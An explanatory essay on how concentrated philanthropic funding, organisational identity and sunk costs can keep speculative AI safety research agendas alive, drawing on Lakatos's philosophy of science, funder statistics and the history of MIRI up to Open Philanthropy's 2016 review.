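# How funding, community identity and sunk costs can lock in speculative AI safety research agendas

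## What it means for a research agenda to be locked in

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, either because people misuse it or because a system acts on goals its makers never intended. Its researchers do not agree on what the central difficulty is, and they divide into research agendas. A research agenda is a connected set of problems and methods that people pursue because they share a premise about what will make AI safe. Often nobody can test the premise when the work begins. Evidence may arrive only years later, and if it is unfavourable one would expect some of the people and money to go elsewhere. Lock-in means that they stay, and that they stay for reasons other than the value the agenda still promises. (Writers on AI also use "lock-in" for a future in which one regime or one set of values becomes permanent.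 That is a separate subject.)

### Who does the research, and who pays for it

The field is small. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from a career-advice nonprofit, puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. About 600 people did technical research in 2025, and about 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. Counts like these cover the staff of organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so they leave out academics who study the same questions under another name. They are also going out of date quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, two organisations that support newcomers, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 safety researchers in 2026, though not all of them will stay in the field.

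Most of these people work for one of four kinds of employer. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI fund their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research rely mainly on donations. University groups combine public and philanthropic grants, and governments fund their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours describes Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, as the largest funder of AI safety work.

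Who can end an agenda depends on where the research is done. At a company, a research director can reassign a team within weeks. The leaders of a nonprofit formally have the same power, but they may have raised money for that agenda, and their donors have a say in the decision. A professor can continue an agenda for as long as they can attract students and grants.

### Two design premises

A design premise is the untested assumption an agenda rests on, without which its problems would not be worth solving.

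One such premise is that safe AI needs a mathematical theory of idealised agents. It underlies agent foundations, the study of how a perfectly rational reasoner should work, which MIRI did most to develop. The argument is that engineers may get only one attempt at a system much more capable than they are, so they should first understand what sound reasoning and stable goals would look like in such a system, at least in an ideal case. Researchers therefore study problems such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and when it should trust a more capable successor that it has built. If engineers can make AI safe without such a theory, or if real systems turn out to look nothing like the ideal, these problems will still be mathematically interesting but will no longer merit safety funding.

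Another premise, in mechanistic interpretability, is that a neural network's concepts can be separated into sparse features. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. The premise means that the numbers passing through a network at any moment are the sum of a few active components from a very large stock, each of which stands for something a person could name. Researchers train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find those components. If networks do not store concepts in this way, building a better autoencoder will not show how they do.

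Researchers can test the premise about how networks store concepts on networks they already have, but they have much less to measure for the premise about what kind of theory engineers will need for a future system. In both cases, however, researchers eventually changed course and publicly explained why.

### Three conditions

People readily call a rival agenda stuck when they mean only that they dislike it. A charge of lock-in needs more than that:

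1. Evidence against the premise has reached the people who decide where staff and money go.
2. Staff and money have not moved in response.
3. The agenda's remaining expected value does not explain why they have not moved.

An agenda counts as locked in only if the decision-makers have seen the evidence against it. A grantmaker who has never seen the damaging result may be badly informed, but she is not locked in. Written replies to critics are good evidence that this condition is met, because they show that someone read the criticism.

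Movement of staff and money is easier to observe. Grants run for years and doctoral students have theses to finish, so it takes time to tell whether anything has changed, and new hires and new grants are the first place to look. An agenda's share of the field is a better measure than its size, because the field has grown so fast that an agenda can gain people every year while its share collapses.

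Most accusations of lock-in are hard to sustain because an agenda can still have the highest expected value after evidence turns against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new evidence cuts the chance that a premise is true from 30 percent to 10 percent, and that the agenda would do 100 units of good if the premise were true. Its expected value falls from 30 units to 10. If the best alternative has a 50 percent chance of doing 10 units of good, it is worth 5, so keeping the budget unchanged is still the right decision. If the agenda's payoff were 40 units instead of 100, its expected value would fall from 12 to 4, and staying would be a mistake. An outsider would see bad news and an unchanged budget in both cases.

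Nobody can measure whether the true figure is nearer 100 or 40, since the payoff would come from preventing a disaster in systems that may not exist yet. People who work on the agenda are best placed to guess, but many of them joined because they already thought the figure was high. Outsiders have less at stake but usually know less. Whether the agenda should grow also depends on the value of the next researcher, not the average one. An agenda may merit five researchers but not fifty, so it can be worth pursuing and still be too big.

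An agenda's expected value also depends on whose losses are counted. A mathematician who leaves an agenda loses skill, which also hurts the field because she will be less productive for a while. She may also lose standing, which hurts only her. If she stays to keep her standing, the agenda's expected value to the field does not explain her choice.

Lock-in is usually impossible to prove, but circumstantial evidence can suggest it. Researchers may continue as before after seeing a result they had said in advance would change their minds. Their stated reasons for continuing may change each time somebody rebuts one. People with no stake in the agenda may also rate it much lower than equally well-informed people who have one.

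### The hard core and the protective belt

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how long it is reasonable to keep a theory that is in trouble. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be refutable by observation, and that scientists should drop it once it has been refuted. Imre Lakatos thought that this condemned too much good science. Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden set out his reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep two theories that were in trouble. They knew for decades that Mercury's orbit shifted in a way Newton's mechanics could not account for, but they kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered something better. Copernicus's astronomy implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift as the earth moves round the sun, but nobody detected the effect until 1838, nearly three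 centuries after he published.

Lakatos proposed instead to judge a whole sequence of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories in a programme share a hard core of central claims. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, and scientists need these further assumptions to derive predictions from it. For example, an astronomer cannot predict what she will see tonight from Newton's laws alone; she also needs the masses, positions and speeds of the planets. If the core and the auxiliary hypotheses together imply an observation that fails to appear, at least one of them must be false, but logic alone does not settle which. Lakatos advised scientists to keep the core and revise the auxiliary hypotheses.

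That could excuse any amount of stubbornness, so Lakatos limited it. In his lecture slides *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith condenses the method into two rules. Scientists should change only the belt, and their changes should be progressive, meaning that they extend the programme's reach or precision. For Lakatos, a programme is progressive if each new theory predicts facts that nobody expected and at least some of those predictions come true. Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to correctly predict the return of a comet. A programme is degenerating if it predicts nothing new or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's usual example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose adherents, he complained, explained each failed prediction after the event.

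A design premise serves as the hard core. Interpretability researchers who get disappointing results from a sparse autoencoder can change its size, its training method or the part of the network they apply it to. These choices all belong to the protective belt. Changing them is reasonable as long as the changes lead to discoveries that other methods would have missed, but it becomes suspect when each change only fixes the last disappointing result.

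Agent foundations needs a different test, because mathematics does not predict observations. Lakatos's idea of a degenerating problem-shift provides one. In the extreme case, researchers solve only problems that they created themselves while working on the original one. His example was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic that would measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. Each problem Carnap met broke into sub-problems, some of which he solved, and these produced further sub-problems. In Musgrave and Pigden's retelling in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the work looked busy and successful to those inside it while it drifted towards technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos did not object to drift if a programme ended up solving a more important problem than the one it started with.

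The standard objection to Lakatos's criteria is that they don't specify when to abandon a research programme. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend argued that a rule that scientists must leave degenerating programmes and funders must stop paying for them would end some programmes that would have recovered, but that without such a rule the theory is hard to tell apart from "anything goes". Lakatos chose to give no such rule. He said that his criteria appraise a programme and do not advise anyone what to do about it, so people may stay with a degenerating programme provided that they admit its failures. Musgrave and Pigden find no developed answer to Feyerabend in Lakatos's surviving letters and regard the problem as still open.

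Lakatos's student Peter Urbach supplied an awkward example. In 1974, working closely with Lakatos, he judged that the research programme that attributed group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, James Flynn documented large rises in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

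Lakatos's distinction is thus useful for assessing the evidence against a premise, but much less useful for estimating a programme's expected value. A degenerating programme may still be worth funding if it costs little and its rivals are poor.

### Neural networks and the case for persistence

Defenders of unpopular research agendas often cite the history of neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Frank Rosenblatt built an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that simple perceptrons cannot learn certain classifications, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many people in AI concluded that the approach was finished. Neural networks returned to favour in the late 1980s, and today's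 leading AI systems are neural networks.

The researchers who persisted with neural networks were right, but they could not yet test their premise properly, and for much of that time an outsider applying Lakatos's criteria might well have told them they were wrong. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded*, an essay on the more recent revival, credits faster processors, which made larger networks and bigger datasets practical, and calls the theoretical advances since the 1980s mostly incremental.

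But the same history includes a case of people leaving too early, and an institutional explanation for it. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, writing in *Social Studies of Science* in 1996, found that specialists read Minsky and Papert's proofs in more than one way. He attributes the verdict that researchers must abandon neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit symbols and rules, which had developed its own system for allocating resources and its own authority structure. His doctoral thesis, *Historical sociology of neural network research*, takes up a more general claim from the sociology of science, that the losing side finds it harder and harder to keep its arguments plausible once a controversy closes. On this account, the concentration of money and authority helped push out a good idea, even though a funder who left neural networks in 1970 would have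 believed he was responding to evidence.

The precedent is also subject to selection bias, because people don't tell stirring stories about programmes that a few loyalists kept alive for twenty years and that then came to nothing. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website, Papert described the usual history of neural networks as a romantic story and suspected that its fairy-tale quality added to the excitement around the field. At most, the case supports keeping some people on an unfashionable premise, at modest cost, in case conditions change. It doesn't support keeping most of a field on a premise that is fashionable but failing.

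### Why AI safety is exposed

AI safety researchers had to choose many of their premises before the systems they worried about existed. 80,000 Hours judges that the field barely existed before 2017. Large language models came later still. Researchers in those years could argue, prove theorems about idealised cases or experiment on small systems. These are all indirect tests, which add to the protective belt the auxiliary hypothesis that the toy system or ideal agent resembles the real one in the ways that matter. When the result is bad, that hypothesis is an obvious thing to blame, and often a reasonable one.

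Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little an indirect test can change an honest researcher's confidence. Suppose she gives a premise a 50 percent chance of being true. A direct test result that is ten times as likely if the premise is false should lower her confidence to 9 percent, giving her an obvious reason to stop. An indirect test result that is only 1.25 times as likely if the premise is false should lower it to 44 percent. Four independent results of that kind would bring it down to 29 percent, a large drop overall, even though no single result seemed to justify quitting.

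While a researcher works on an agenda, her organisation hires, trains students and raises money. By the time more capable models made better tests possible, people were already working on several of the early premises, which also had followers and donors.

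## How concentrated funding shapes which agendas survive

A research agenda can continue despite evidence against it only if someone keeps funding it. Outside the AI companies, the funder is often a philanthropist, and Coefficient Giving gives more philanthropic money to AI safety than all other funders combined.

### How concentrated the money is

The fullest public figures are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from Manifund, which is itself a small funder. Manifund last updated it on 1 November 2026.

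| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m |
| Smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave 72 percent of the 2025 total for AI safety and is expected to give 54 percent in 2026. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the shares. A field with one funder scores 1, one with two equal funders scores 0.5, and one with ten equal funders scores 0.1. With each smaller funder counted separately, AI safety scored 0.54 in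 2025 and should score 0.33 in 2026, the same as a field with three equal funders. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 0.18 is highly concentrated.

Coefficient Giving's spending is rising fast, but Manifund expects the other funders' combined total to grow faster, from $157 million to $852 million, which would reduce Coefficient Giving's share. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone.

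Many of these figures are estimates, and those for 2026 are the least certain. By November the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants. Without the $250 million that Manifund expects from it, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be 62 percent and the index 0.42. Manifund's figure of $200 million for Longview comes from recruitment material that Longview has since removed. Some rows also overlap. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of its own. Funders often commit several years' money at once, so a year's commitments can exceed what grantees will spend that year.

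The totals also leave out government programmes and AI companies' in-house research. An interpretability team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind can continue its work without Coefficient Giving's approval. Concentrated funding matters most for agendas without company backing, such as agent foundations.

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated funding is among funders, not how varied the research is. Research could be varied under one funder or uniform under twenty. Showing that concentration narrows research also requires an account of how a dominant funder affects what researchers choose to do.

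### From one buyer to fewer kinds of research

Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony. Sellers in such a market have to accept the buyer's terms because they have nowhere else to go. Critics of the funding of AI safety argue that researchers are in nearly the same position. (Their number includes an adviser to wealthy donors who acknowledges that he would gain business if donors listened to him.)

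The comparison with a monopsonist doesn't hold for pay. An ordinary monopsonist uses its position to pay less, whereas Coefficient Giving says it encourages its grantees to plan for larger budgets and higher salaries. Its power is that it can influence what kind of work researchers offer, even without wanting to.

A group that gets most of its income from one funder will try to guess the funder's views before it decides what to study, so the funder may never have to refuse anything. The evidence that this happens is mostly testimony, some of it from the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a forum post about Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. In that discussion, Moskovitz accepted a critic's account of how other people in the community felt. He wrote that, on that account, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", though he had not intended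 one.

A grantee at Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, complained in the same discussion that Open Philanthropy had repeatedly discouraged work on new ways for other donors to give. The grantee wrote that most of the discouragement came in casual conversations with staff and people close to them, so the claim is hard to check. Another participant doubted that the projects needed Open Philanthropy's money, since Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, already funded them. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that staff might have dissuaded anyone from diversifying the field's funding.

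Researchers who anticipate a funder's views will also write proposals to fit them. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with a list of initiatives it would like to fund. Founders who need money have a reason to pick something from that list.

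Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders do not receive promising applications. That may be true, but the same shortage would appear if researchers held back ideas they expected funders to reject. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what the same people would have proposed to a funder with different preferences.

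When most proposals go to one funder, that funder's blind spots become the field's. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges this danger, describing itself and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and inviting other donors to correct its blind spots. It says technical safety research became more valuable as AI systems became more capable, but that it was slow to act on this view and was still catching up in 2025. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, started in 2023, was already making some grants in the area. But that fund gave only about $15 million in 2025, so it could not have made up for much of the delay. This example shows that Coefficient Giving was slow to start funding an area, but it isn't evidence that Coefficient Giving also fails to stop funding work when it should.

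According to the same article, when other donors ask for advice, Coefficient Giving can typically recommend grants that it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning those that Good Ventures would make with a little more money. If so, some of the work that Coefficient Giving, the field's main evaluator, rates most highly goes unfunded because it does not suit Good Ventures. The article gives the example of conservative groups that work on AI policy. However, the estimate comes from an appeal for new donors, and a high figure makes that appeal more persuasive.

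If a dominant funder withdraws, other funders may be too small to take its place. Suppose that in 2025 Coefficient Giving had dropped an agenda that received a tenth of its AI money, about $41 million. The other funders in Manifund's bulletin gave a total of $157 million, so they would have had to divert about a quarter of their giving to fill the gap. If their 2026 budgets turn out as Manifund expects, replacing a tenth of Coefficient Giving's money would take about 12 percent of theirs, which would still be difficult, but much less so.

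Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. A grantee with such a limit can accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures for every dollar it raises elsewhere. If it loses a dollar from a smaller donor, it may have to forgo a dollar from Good Ventures as well.

A grantee with many donors may still get most of its money from one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit FAR.AI received more than $30 million in commitments for 2025. The principal supporters it names include Coefficient Giving, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. But a grant record on Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* page shows a single three-year grant of $28.7 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in September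 2025. If the record is accurate, one funder supplied most of the money.

### When a funder leaves

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which soon became a major funder of work on AI and other catastrophic risks. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Grantees lost funding for reasons unrelated to the merits of their research.

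FTX's collapse also left the field more dependent on Good Ventures. In the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz recalled that "it felt like plurality was happening" when FTX appeared, and that he became fixated on the lack of other donors as soon as it was gone.

Good Ventures caused a smaller shock in 2024, when it stopped funding several areas. Together, these areas made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one of its main fields. Good Ventures said that working on so many causes had stretched it too thin, and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it.

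Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring research on digital minds, meaning research on whether AI systems could have moral standing, but in 2024 Good Ventures was not willing to fund it. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to funding it. Neither announcement mentioned any finding that had made the question look less promising in 2024 or more promising in 2025.

Other funders replaced only part of the money. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. A contributor to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* said that another foundation, The Navigation Fund, had agreed to support the insect welfare work through 2026, but that other invertebrate and wild-animal projects had no secure funding. The contributor guessed that Rethink Priorities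 had also lost a significant amount for research on digital sentience. It had since raised some money for that work but had no long-term commitments.

Most of that research was about animals, and AI safety has more donors. Still, when Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, announced the exits, he called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI safety.

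The FTX collapse and the 2024 exits give a research group a reason to keep a premise its funder likes, even when its own researchers have begun to doubt it. If the group switches to another premise and the funder does not follow, it may find nobody else to pay for the new work. The two events are not themselves examples of lock-in, since in both cases the funding disappeared.

### The case for a single strong funder

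Concentration can also make lock-in less likely. When evidence turns against an agenda, its critics have to convince only one organisation. In a field with many funders, the agenda's supporters can keep asking until one agrees to pay. A single funder can also act quickly. Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, and could presumably decide against renewing a grant just as fast.

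A single funder is more likely than several independent funders to cut off a failed agenda completely, but also more likely to keep funding it in full. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any funder has a 30 percent chance of wrongly continuing to support a failed agenda. If there is only one funder, the agenda loses all its money 70 percent of the time and keeps all of it 30 percent of the time. If five equal funders decide independently, all five withdraw only 17 percent of the time, and all five continue less than 1 percent of the time. On average, 30 percent of the money stays in both cases.

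Now suppose the agenda is good, and each funder has a 30 percent chance of wrongly dropping it. The agenda has a 30 percent chance of losing all its funding if it has one funder, but only about a 0.2 percent chance if it has five who decide independently. This matters because an agenda is hard to restart once its researchers have taken other jobs and nobody is training students in its methods. Research on neural networks recovered from such a period only because a few people had kept working on them.

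The benefit of having several funders disappears if they all make the same mistakes. Funders who hire from the same community, read the same critics and ask the same experts for advice may behave much like one funder.

A large funder can also try to create variety internally. One team at Coefficient Giving plans for the possibility that AI will transform the world within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Open Philanthropy also made grants to MIRI while publicly expressing doubts about its research. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* argued that it was "increasingly incorrect" to think of the organisation as one unified funder making decisions from the top, because donors other than Good Ventures had supplied about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024. That figure covers all its causes, and its first pooled fund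 was for reducing lead poisoning, so the figure is weak evidence about AI safety.

Varied interests among a funder's staff help only if the donor accepts them. In 2024, some Open Philanthropy staff wanted to explore research on digital minds, but the donor, Good Ventures, overruled them. An independent funder with the same interest could have gone ahead.

### Whether new donors bring new judgement

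Stock-market listings are about to make many people in AI very rich. Olson (2026) predicted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their own shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price. If even a small part of this money goes to AI safety, Coefficient Giving could lose its dominance as a funder.

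Very little of the money has arrived. Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's listing documents, the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Not all of the money will go to AI safety, since global health and animal welfare charities are also competing for it.

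New donors can also add money without adding independent judgement about which agendas to fund. Coefficient Giving already advises more than 20 individual donors to AI safety, and in October 2026 it appointed a managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists. A donor who follows that advice increases the field's funding but leaves the choice of agendas with Coefficient Giving. By contrast, SFF's own recommenders assessed the applications in its main 2026 grant round. Moskovitz paid for $29 million of the $63 million recommended and Tallinn paid for the rest, so Moskovitz's money reached researchers whom Coefficient Giving's staff had not chosen.

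The OpenAI Foundation could become the second-largest funder in the field. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reported that the foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, but it has not said how fast it will spend the money. Research on controlling AI will receive only part of the money, because the foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* defines AI resilience to include biological threats, cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the foundation's AI resilience team, and researchers have no way to apply for safety grants. In July 2026 the foundation recruited the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, taking an experienced grantmaker from another funder.

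People who built a company may well favour research that fits its approach. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that much of its internal work goes into methods that can keep pace with more capable models. It also defends iterative deployment, or releasing gradually more capable systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. A researcher who thinks that engineers may get only one attempt at a highly capable system rejects the premise of iterative deployment. Until a foundation close to OpenAI publishes its AI grants, it will be hard to judge whether the foundation would fund her.

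A company can pay for research without choosing the projects, as OpenAI has done. It argues that the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions, and it let the UK's AI Security Institute decide how to grant its contribution to such work, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). But such arrangements can change. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropic donors in setting up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. After Meridian announced that it was closing, the Forum, the companies' own industry association, took over the fund. The Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent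 bottlenecks.

Anthropic's employees could make funding depend on a wider range of judgements, because each of them can decide separately what to support, and they don't all think alike. The people Takvim lists as having pledged a share of their income include Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, and Jacob Coxon, who left it and warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control. But most of the potential donors chose to work at a company that builds frontier AI, and most of their wealth is in its shares. They may be reluctant to fund an agenda which implies that Anthropic should stop building such systems, both because they disagree with it and because the agenda's success would cost them money.

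Some funders try to avoid such conflicts. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, takes none from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving says that, by default, it and Good Ventures will donate their shares in the AI companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation.

A fall in the value of AI companies could also hit several funders at once. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that the next wave of safety money depends on two IPOs. If AI shares fell sharply, the founders' pledges, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the employees' donations would all shrink. The Herfindahl index counts these donors separately, but a research group funded by all of them could lose most of its income in the same year, much as the Future Fund's grantees did in 2022.

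## How an organisation's identity holds a premise in place: the case of MIRI

Funders decide whether to pay for an agenda, but the people working on it are usually the first to see that it is failing. How they respond depends partly on what they think their organisation is for.

An organisation defined by a goal, such as preventing an AI catastrophe, can drop one approach and try another. If it is instead defined by a method, such as developing the mathematics of idealised agents, a design premise is part of its identity.

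The premise then becomes harder to give up each year. The mission statement names the method, so people who doubt the method do not apply for jobs, and interviewers prefer candidates who already see why the work matters. Donors who doubt the premise give elsewhere. Eventually almost everyone the director talks to accepts it. If evidence turns against the premise, she has to tell her staff that the organisation no longer needs their skills, tell donors that she will not finish what they paid for, and explain what the organisation now does. Staff departures would worry donors, and if donors then left, more staff would lose their jobs. It is much easier to decide that the evidence is not yet conclusive. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because the people most likely to object never joined.

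MIRI is a good test of this account because it has changed strategy several times and published its reasons. It has also defined its mission both by a method and by an outcome. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the mission as creating formal tools with which people can cleanly design and analyse general-purpose AI. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) told donors that its mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. An organisation with the second mission could give up formal tools and still pursue it, but an organisation with the first could not.

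### Karnofsky's critique and the turn to mathematics

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. As Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounted in 2024, Yudkowsky came to believe that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. It had already abandoned one founding premise, then, though it was very young at the time and had little to lose. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in how to reason well.

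*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) is the best-known early criticism. In it, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He disputed the institute's premise that working out a theory of "Friendly" goals would make a very powerful AI safe. He thought that switching on such an AI would end in disaster more than 90 percent of the time, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the theory, because nobody would have tested it by experiment. He complained that the institute had ignored a safer design, an AI that, like Google Maps, calculates the best option and displays it without acting on it. He also thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant to the AI that people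 eventually built.

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation come close to describing how identity protects a premise. He wrote that the institute was too selective about whom it hired and whose feedback it took seriously, because it looked for people who shared its preconceptions. It also missed chances to test itself by not aiming for achievements that outsiders would find impressive. When people rejected its arguments, it often seemed to conclude that they were less rational, and so it learned nothing from the rejection. Supporters had told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because the stakes were so high. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's most prominent members did too.

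Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing.

In April of the following year, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Of its three activities, it kept only research. The Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation, took over its courses on reasoning, and Singularity University acquired its annual conference.

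The reorganisation dealt with another of Karnofsky's complaints, that most of the institute's time went on activities with little connection to its goals. But it also made the institute depend far more on the premise he disputed. Before, if the institute had stopped believing its theory, it would still have had a conference to run and courses to teach.

MIRI's choice of a new name does not fit the identity account. The institute needed a new name because, as MIRI (2013) told its supporters, it had agreed to avoid confusion with Singularity University. According to MIRI's *Greetings From The Executive Director*, the researchers it consulted advised a very general name, since an organisation's activities can change. Some also said they could feel awkward working somewhere that sounded "partisan". MIRI followed the advice, so its name at least did not commit it to a method.

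### The 2016 review

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which carried out the most thorough published outside assessment of agent foundations. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months and received five. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

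Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Two of them reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the remaining result, on what it called logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so it presented the work to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and whether it would help make advanced AI safer. The advisors and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

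The advisors thought the work was technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. The exception was one paper that its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisors added that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

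The comparison is less damaging to MIRI than it sounds, because Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. It did so partly to learn what another hire would contribute and partly to avoid work on which Christiano had collaborated. The verdict is therefore better evidence about the value of expanding MIRI than about that of its best researchers.

The advisors generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if people developed transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Ten years later, deep learning has produced all the leading AI systems, so that scenario looks much more likely now. However, some advisors thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if pursued effectively.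 Christiano, who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The advisors were not entirely neutral, since Amodei and Olah had helped write a different safety agenda, centred on machine learning.

Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably would not be impressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was right, their lack of enthusiasm should hardly have changed anyone's opinion, because a result that is equally likely either way is not evidence. MIRI deserves credit for making the prediction in advance. But the prediction also implied that an ordinary expert review could not count against the agenda, and donors had few other ways to check it.

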